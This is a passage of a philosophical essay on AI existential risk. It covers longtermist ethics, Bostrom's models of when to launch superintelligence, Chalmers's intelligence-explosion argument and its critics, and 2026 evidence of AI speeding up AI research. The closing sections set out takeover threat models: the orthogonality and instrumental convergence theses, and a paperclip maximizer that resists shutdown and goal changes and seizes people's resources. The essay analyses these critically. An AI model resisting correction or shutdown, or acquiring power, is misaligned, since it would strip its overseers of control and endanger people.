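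Longtermists usually reply with what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations everyone alive is someone who would not have existed under a different policy. Suppose we choose a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. The victims would never have been born under a safer policy, so as long as their lives were worth living, our choice was worse for none of them. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives us no objection to it, and Parfit thought it would be better if the officials who decide about nuclear energy never learned this.

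The reply succeeds against the strict view, which gives no weight to nearly everyone in the distant future or to people who never exist. But the longtermists' alternative is also uncomfortable, because adding up happiness leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion. An undecided person might give some weight to each view. But if the number of possible future people is as large as Bostrom's estimates, even a slight weight on the view that counts them will outweigh everything else in an expected-value calculation, which is also a problem.

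### Tiny chances of enormous value

Suppose a stranger threatens to create an immense amount of suffering unless you hand over your wallet. You are almost sure that the stranger is lying, but if the threat is big enough, even a small chance that it is true gives paying the higher expected value. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and they call a theory fanatical if it lets minute probabilities of huge payoffs dominate our choices. Beard and Torres point out that we can treat Bostrom's 2013 conclusion in the same way. Perhaps we should reject a theory that ranks cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point above saving billions of living people.

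Ignoring small probabilities isn't a good alternative to expected value. Suppose we disregard any risk of disaster below one in a million. Then a million factories could each impose a risk just under that limit on the same city, and the city would have about a 63% chance of disaster even though every owner had followed the rule. Any replacement for expected value has to deal with cases like this, and the known ones have odd results of their own.

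A more practical reply is that AI risk doesn't resemble Pascal's mugging. Most people who worry about it put the danger at several percent or more, and think a serious effort by companies and governments could reduce it noticeably. No single donor will make much difference, but the same is true of a single voter. This reply seems right, but if the case for AI safety rests on ordinary probabilities, it doesn't need the 10⁵⁴ years, and the calculations that do need them are still open to the objection.

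### Knowing what will help

Delaying a stranger at a crossing for a few seconds may change when a child is conceived, and therefore who that child's descendants are. Philosophers call our ignorance of such effects cluelessness. Greaves has argued that random effects like this one needn't trouble us much, because they are as likely to be good as bad. Cases are harder when we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects but no idea how to weigh them.

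Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security might move the work from companies to militaries, or better chips might accumulate during the pause and make progress afterwards more sudden than it would have been. Each is plausible, and nobody knows how to weigh them against the benefits for people living a million years from now.

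Longtermists answer that extinction is the exception because it is permanent, so preventing it would have at least one lasting consequence. Greaves and MacAskill use the detection of dangerous asteroids as an example. Asteroid detection has a foreseeable benefit and few ways to make a strike more likely, whereas work on making AI safe could easily speed up AI development. A lasting effect might also be bad, if the future contains more suffering than happiness.

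Thorstad has a different worry about lasting effects. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction this century and in every later century, and each century we survive has the same value. The expected future is then 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to nine centuries. Now we work hard and reduce this century's risk from 10% to 9%. The expected future grows to 9.1 centuries, so all we have gained is a tenth of a century. In general:

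gain = (share of this century's risk removed) × (value of one century)

If the same danger returns every century, removing all of this century's danger gains exactly one century, whether that danger was 1% or 50%. In Bostrom's picture, where we are safe once we get through the present, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a hundred thousand centuries, a million times as much as when the danger recurs. To have even odds of lasting a billion years, we would need to get the risk below about one in 14 million per century.

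If existential risk stays high, the future is likely to be short, and there is much less to save. This weakens the common argument that reducing the risk is astronomically valuable because the risk is high. Longtermists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end when we have better institutions, settlements in space or an aligned superintelligence to protect us. That could be true, but the astronomical estimates of value then depend on the risk soon falling very low and staying there. For AI, they depend on the same technology being extremely dangerous now but able to protect us almost perfectly later.

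Another complaint is that longtermism has given us few new things to do. *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet* argues that work on existential risk was under way before 2017 and that general appeals to think ahead are very old. MacAskill's *Better Futures*, a series of essays he published with colleagues at Forethought in 2025, can serve as an answer, because it is about improving the futures in which we survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving civilization will on average achieve only a tenth of what it could. Our prospects are then worth 8% of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

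On these numbers, there is far more to gain from improving the future than from making our survival more likely, though they don't show whether anyone can improve it. MacAskill thinks AI may make this possible, because AI systems that don't age or change their minds could keep enforcing whatever institutions we set up for an extremely long time. He suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, and deciding early how to divide resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. Cluelessness is a bigger problem for these efforts than for preventing asteroid impacts, because almost everyone can recognize extinction but people disagree about what a better civilization would look like. A mistake would also do more harm if it lasted for a million years than if we could correct it.

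### Counting only people alive now

We can worry about AI without settling any of these disputes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone twenty years from now, and count only people who are alive today. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 7 billion of today's 8.2 billion people will still be alive then. The expected toll is 5% of 7 billion, or 350 million deaths, several times as many as in the Second World War.

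If we could lower the risk from AI from 5% to 4%, we would save 70 million lives in expectation. If a very good malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, saving that many people would cost it $350 billion, so reducing the AI risk would be the better use of money if it cost less than that. We might halve that figure because malaria mostly kills small children, who have more years to lose, but it would still be an enormous sum. The calculation includes only people alive now, not their unborn grandchildren, let alone 10²³ people a century. Its weak points are the 5% estimate and the assumption that we know how to lower the risk.

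Longtermism makes a difference when the risk is much smaller. At a one in 100,000 chance of the same catastrophe, the expected toll is 70,000 living people, fewer than die of all causes in half a day. A strong longtermist might still put that risk ahead of malaria, but someone who counts only the living would not. They would also disagree about Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. If only living people count, the first is very nearly as bad as the second, so preventing a pandemic that kills 99% of people matters almost as much as preventing AI from killing everyone.

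How fast to build superintelligence also depends partly on whether future people count. If only people alive now count, each year of delay matters because some of them will die before the technology could help them. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, already noted that this perspective favours speed.

### When superintelligence should arrive

Bostrom worked this out in detail in 2026. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without it, since everyone alive is going to die of something. He assumes that living people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now, compared with never launching,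 raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If people gained only twenty years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk. His comparison leaves out the option of waiting, and it treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as one of 40. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

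His next model allows for waiting. Each year safety research removes a fixed fraction of the risk, and each year some of the people who could have benefited die. The best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best.

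If the risk is again 5% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers it by half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people in the model die that year, so waiting isn't worth it. It makes sense to wait only while the risk is above about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, we should wait a little over nine years and then launch, with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

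The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for short delays. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year and that the average person has 40 years left. With 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom himself cites 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Most people alive now will still be alive in five years and could still benefit. With the actual death rate, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%. A 5% risk would be worth taking at once, but at 10% it would be better to wait several years.

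Bostrom tries many variations. Caring less about distant years usually favours a later launch, as does aversion to risk. Expecting life to be much better after the launch favours an earlier one. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off also favours speed. In most variations the best delay is short, from a few months to several years, and it does the most good between a system being ready and its full release, when researchers can test the system itself. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

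Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long worried about AI, was unpersuaded by the caveats in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, he treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would use the surgery metaphor to suggest that speed is good and then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that this could be part of a more plausible view. In the paper's preface, he mentions a plan to repeat the analysis for a view that also counts future generations, but adds that this "might never get done".

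Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) gives some idea of the result. It weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity while we wait. Even then, Binder found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more. If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, and the risk from launching starts at the same 5% with research still removing a tenth of it each year, it is best to wait about sixteen years, until that risk falls below 1%. In Bostrom's model, which counts only the living, it is best to launch at once.

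## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Bostrom's and Binder's models of when to launch a superintelligence assume that someone will be able to build one. The classic reason for expecting this comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than we can, and those could design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and described the first ultraintelligent machine as "the last invention that man need ever make".

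Few academics took notice of Good's reasoning. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated it as a formal argument with numbered premises, hoping that anyone who rejected the conclusion would say which premise was false. He acknowledged that others, mostly outside universities, had already discussed his main themes.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper, written by philosophers, AI researchers and others. Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He counted about fifteen that endorsed or were sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, and about seven that rejected it outright. By his count, only three of those seven dealt with his premises in any detail.

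### Three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
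3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line also includes the words "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are cautious for this subject. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay he later marked as obsolete, predicted a singularity by 2021.

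Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores and human culture are improving anyway and would eventually get us to AI++. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries. That would produce some extraordinarily clever people, but the gain is far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a shortage of money or a decision not to go ahead could each do this. In a post on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected that allowing for defeaters reduces the argument to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". The objection would be fair if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence,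 but Chalmers explicitly rules out that reading. If very intelligent machines turned out to be no better than we are at designing machines, for example, they would lack the ability itself, and the amplification premise would be false.

Pigliucci, who was writing about a talk Chalmers gave in New York, also complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and gave no reasons for his premises. The published paper defines all three terms and gives reasons for the premises. Pigliucci's better point was that intelligence is hard to define and harder to measure, and Chalmers devoted a separate version of the argument to that problem.

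### Reasons to expect AI and AI+

Chalmers bases his case for the equivalence premise mainly on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. He concludes that we will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be AI.

Some philosophers deny that any computer could do what a brain does, and others deny that an emulation would have a mind. Chalmers replies to the first group that the argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. If the brain uses exotic quantum processes, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. He replies to the second group that he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, and that a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world even if it has no inner life.

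Chalmers also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected in their commentary that our own existence tells us little about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Even if intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone asking the question would be living on such a planet. Chalmers thought the separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses was better evidence, because this selection effect doesn't explain it away. But he conceded enough of the objection to give the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

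The extension premise requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Most software is extendible. If a learning program reaches human level, its makers can probably improve the program or train it for longer.

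Emulation is Chalmers's best reason to expect AI, but it is a poor route to AI+, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. He accepts this and suggests that emulations would help us find an extendible method. Igor Aleksander, one of the commentators, thought we could never design a mind better than ours without complete knowledge of how our own works. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce one without that knowledge. Later developments support his reply, since companies now train very capable models with no complete theory of human thought and only a partial understanding of the models.

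### Ten percent at a time

The amplification premise is Good's argument restated as a proof by induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can create a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, intelligence keeps rising along the series and eventually reaches AI++. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

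Suppose each generation designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. After n generations, capability is 1.1ⁿ times what it was at the start, so it has grown a hundredfold when:

n = ln 100 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.3

The 49th generation passes that mark. Now suppose a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Then the most that capability can ever reach is:

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

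It levels off about 21% above where it started. The first three generations add 18 of those 21 percentage points, and all later generations together add the other three.

Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so someone who saw only the first generation couldn't tell which one they were in. The outcome is also very sensitive to how quickly the gains shrink:

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Final capability, if the first gain is 10% |
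|---|---|
| 100% | No limit |
| 98% | About 130 times the start |
| 97% | About 26 times |
| 95% | About 7 times |
| 50% | About 1.2 times |

If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, the difference between 97% and 98% determines whether we reach it. Nobody can estimate future returns to AI design that precisely, which is why diminishing returns are the central objection to the argument and why that objection is so hard to settle.

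Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, pointed out in his commentary that a series of shrinking increases can converge on a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by defining each step as an increase of at least δ. The definition does rule it out, but if the gains shrink as McDermott described, eventually no system can create a successor that improves on it by δ, and the claim that every system can is false. Chalmers agreed that this claim was open to question. He thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

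He offers little support for it. He suggests that a 10% gain in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. Even among humans, he says, a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also objects that intelligence isn't the same as design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right.

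A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley parodied the argument. If we could train a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, that person could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggested that the limits of pupils' brains would soon reduce the gains, whereas AI designers might not face a similar limit. That is a plausible claim about AI, but Good's reasoning alone doesn't support it.

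Chalmers argues that even if intelligence levels off, AI could still surpass humans through speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems as capable as humans take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would eventually end this. But a system that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us even if none of its ideas were better than a human genius's. Marcus Hutter, in his commentary *Can Intelligence Explode?*, also distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and considers whether intelligence has an upper bound.

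### Doing without "intelligence"

Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that intelligence is a single thing comparable across humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument in terms of two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with G. H is a capacity we care about that rises along with G. For example, G might be programming ability, and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

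More exactly, let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if:

- we can create a system with more G than we have, so G′(us) > G(us); and
- for any two systems a and b in the series that follows, if a has more G, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

If our first creation has δ times as much G as we do, it can create a system with at least δ times as much G as its own, and so on. After n generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as any level of H is guaranteed once G is high enough. For example, if δ is 1.1 and a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, H would take 73 generations to increase a hundredfold, while G would take 49.

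This answers the objection about intelligence, but not the one about diminishing returns. The second condition builds the proportionality thesis into the definition of "self-amplifying", so in the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains, G isn't self-amplifying.

The restatement also raises the question of which abilities would explode. An explosion in programming ability wouldn't necessarily make anyone wiser or better at making peace. Chalmers suggests that an indirect link may be enough. For example, good designers might be good at creating happy systems, if they chose to, even if they aren't especially happy themselves.

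### What could stop an explosion

Chalmers classifies the ways the argument could fail by which part of it fails. Structural obstacles are reasons why no capacity amplifies itself for long. He thinks the most serious of these is diminishing returns. Another is that intelligence might have a limit close to our level, though it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. A third is that we might be unable to create anything more intelligent than ourselves.

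Correlation obstacles arise if some capacity explodes but the abilities we care about don't rise with it. Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, arise if systems can create better successors but don't. They might run out of energy or money, or a war might stop them. An AI+ might also decide that creating a successor wasn't in its interest, much as we might.

Chalmers thought choices of this kind were the most likely to prevent an explosion, though he wasn't confident that anything would. He asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might block AI+ because of the danger. The consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first.

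The philosopher Jesse Prinz gave another reason to expect a defeater. He argued that if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already created vast numbers of simulated worlds, and we are probably living in one. In that case, our creators would destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to whoever was running them.

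### Thorstad on growth

A panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers criticized a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes, and was especially annoyed by the idea of a singularity. Thorstad agrees with the panel, but his approach is unusual because he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the claim that extraordinary growth would follow, which he thinks requires extraordinary evidence.

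Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s to less than one. Computer chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't change this, because the problems themselves get harder.

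This is a strong argument against assuming constant returns. But chips kept improving throughout that decline because companies kept increasing their research effort. If AI systems do the research, better systems and more copies of them increase that effort. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and we can't learn that from the history of human research.

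Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be improved, the whole process is only ten times faster. Power stations and chip factories take time to build, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Finally, he argues that enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings, the standard measure of players' strength. The Elo result is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems, because the scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo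 is exponential growth in those odds. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that for any measure on which intelligence explodes, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't.

Thorstad is more convincing about Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as:

rate of change = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does its own design work, that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I², and intelligence grows to infinity in a finite time. In Bostrom's example, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at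 18 months.

Bostrom bases the falling recalcitrance on the history of computing, where he supposes that capacity doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But effort grew, as the eighteenfold fall in research productivity shows. Once corrected for this growth, the same history suggests that recalcitrance rises. Thorstad compares such models to a 1960 paper that fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has been slowing for decades.

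None of this refutes Chalmers, who claimed much less than Bostrom. Thorstad remarks that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But twenty years is well within the "decades" that Chalmers allowed for getting from AI+ to AI++.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. Forecasts have since become much shorter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress than the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo does, but his median date for full automation is still 2040. Chalmers would have been surprised to see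 even human-level AI by then. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. These forecasts bear on the equivalence and extension premises, for which Chalmers's "within centuries" now looks very cautious.

Evidence on the amplification premise is newer. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic in 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its main estimate comes from an index of benchmark scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of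 the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the researchers are confident faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models from other companies, and it mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

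Still, this is an early stage of the feedback Good described. People continue to run the research, and AI makes them faster. Chalmers allowed that an explosion could in principle start with systems below the human level if they could improve themselves or design better systems, but he wasn't sure any such systems would exist. Anthropic's models seem to be at least part of such a system.

A doubled pace doesn't establish the proportionality thesis, however, because the first step is the same whether the gains continue or fade. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that the trend implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, as the proportionality thesis claims. There is some evidence for the thesis in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks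 or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is better evidence than the example of Turing, because it comes from a field that has had seventy years to use up its easy discoveries.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra judged from METR's findings that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

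Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested a narrower ability that matters for the extension premise, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. AI models decided what to try on eight open-ended research problems, and a separate coding system, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power, a multiplier of 2.3. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be small. If the lead is real, machines are already better than the experts they were tested against at one important part of AI research, though this is far from AI+ across the board.

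The result also bears on bottlenecks. AI research needs computing power for experiments, and new chips are slow to arrive, but a researcher who needs half as many experiments can do twice as much research with the existing chips. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. When they measured the same models by their final scores, however, they found no change of pace. Whether progress has sped up depends in this case on the scale used, as Chalmers said it might.

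Models do worse at judging which research is worth doing, which bears on his correlation obstacle. Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the estimated 77% for human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison is imperfect, since a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good. But the two results suggest that models' skills at running research and choosing it don't necessarily improve together.

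Erdil doubts the amplification premise. He and Kokotajlo discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. That would be twenty times the normal pace, while METR's estimate is about two times. Erdil thinks the present evidence is too weak for much confidence that the feedback will last that long, and gives such a singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. As Patel notes, they agree that this isn't a huge difference and that even the lower figure is high enough that governments need a plan.

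Kokotajlo predicts that we will probably lose control of AI within a few years if nobody substantially slows the companies down. A deliberate slowdown is the kind of defeater Chalmers thought most likely, but it would face the problem the West Point cadets raised. Both men think that if a global treaty is necessary, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

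## The superintelligence with goals of its own

An intelligence explosion would not by itself be a disaster, since a superintelligence might do only what people wanted. Bostrom gave the best-known reasons to expect otherwise. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out two theses about the goals of intelligent machines. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he combined them with further claims to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome, meaning what will probably happen unless people make a special effort to prevent it. His argument runs roughly like this:

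1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as protecting themselves and gaining resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it.
4. It is very hard to give a machine a goal that stays safe when the machine has that much power.
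5. Our bodies contain useful atoms, and we depend on resources that the machine could put to other uses.
6. So, by default, the first superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom worded the early steps of his argument cautiously, writing that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life from Earth, "could easily" have goals unlike ours and "would likely" have reasons to acquire resources without limit. These claims show that a catastrophe could happen, but the word "default" implies that it probably would. Summaries of the book often omit this caution. A university handout, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, applies the convergence thesis to "all superintelligent systems", where Bostrom wrote "many intelligent agents".

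### Almost any goal

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

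Bostrom argues that intelligence would not necessarily stop a machine from pursuing worthless goals. David Hume's view that beliefs never move us to act without some desire supports this claim, but Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might never acquire those beliefs, or might have another desire strong enough to override them. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called that irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and that kind of intelligence is what makes a machine powerful.

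In a footnote, Bostrom says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it doesn't imply we could easily give a superintelligence any goal we chose. It also doesn't establish which goals are likely. A bicycle lock can take any four-digit code, but owners are more likely to choose some codes, such as their birthdays, than others.

Bostrom does address likelihood elsewhere in the paper, where he says it is probably easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This was a reasonable guess if engineers were going to write the goal themselves. It is less obvious today, because companies train their most capable models on enormous amounts of human writing, from which the models learn a great deal about what people value.

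### Useful for almost any goal

Bostrom's convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea and discusses five examples:

- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
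- **Keeping its goal:** if its goal changes, nobody may pursue the old one.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** better thinking leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology:** it gets more from the same materials.
- **Resources:** more matter and energy allow it to do more of almost anything.

He gives exceptions to most of these. Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Even intelligence isn't always worth having. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

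Bostrom's most important exception concerns resources. An agent with equally powerful rivals may find that they already hold whatever it wants, or that taking it isn't worth the effort. Bostrom says we don't fully understand how superintelligences would reason about one another, and that this may qualify his examples. His case for unlimited expansion is mainly about an agent with no serious rivals, so the most alarming form of instrumental convergence depends on the agent already having a decisive advantage.

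Whether the first system would have such an advantage depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose one project is six months ahead of the next and both improve at the same rate. The leader is about 67 million times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every week, but only 19% more capable if it doubles every two years.

### Possible, likely, and likely in practice

We can read each claim in at least three ways:

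| Claim | Possible | Likely | Likely under actual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | A superintelligence could have goals that leave us out | Many that people might build would have such goals | Those that companies train would have them |
| Instrumental convergence | Power would help with many goals | Many agents would seek some power | Trained systems would seek enough to disempower humanity |
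| Decisive advantage | One system could outrun all others | The first one probably would | It would do so despite rivals, governments and its maker's safeguards |
| Difficulty of specifying goals | A mistake could be fatal | Most attempts would contain one | Training and testing would fail to remove it |

Bostrom's 2012 paper concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence would share our values or leave us alone. He supports this modest conclusion well, and it requires little more than the "possible" column. The claim that catastrophe is the default outcome requires something close to the last column. Companies don't pick minds at random from all possible minds, so even if a claim about most possible minds were true, we couldn't infer from it what companies' methods produce.

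### The paperclip maximizer

Bostrom's most famous example is an AI system that runs a paperclip factory. Step by step, it works like this:

1. The owner gives the system one final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system becomes superintelligent.
2. Intelligence makes it better at producing paperclips. By the orthogonality thesis, nothing guarantees that it will also come to want something more sensible.
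3. There will be fewer paperclips if the owner switches it off or changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.
4. More metal, energy and computing power mean more paperclips. The goal has no upper limit, so the system never has enough.
5. People might interfere, and they are using land, energy and atoms that could go into paperclips.
6. If the system has a decisive advantage, it takes them.

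This can happen without the system hating people or malfunctioning. Asking for a fixed number of paperclips doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the owner asks for exactly a million, and the system calculates a 99.9999% probability that it has made them. A recount would raise that to 99.99999%. The gain is only 0.0000009 of the value of success, but stopping gains nothing, so the system recounts and then perhaps builds better instruments to count with. Bostrom made the same point about a system whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips.

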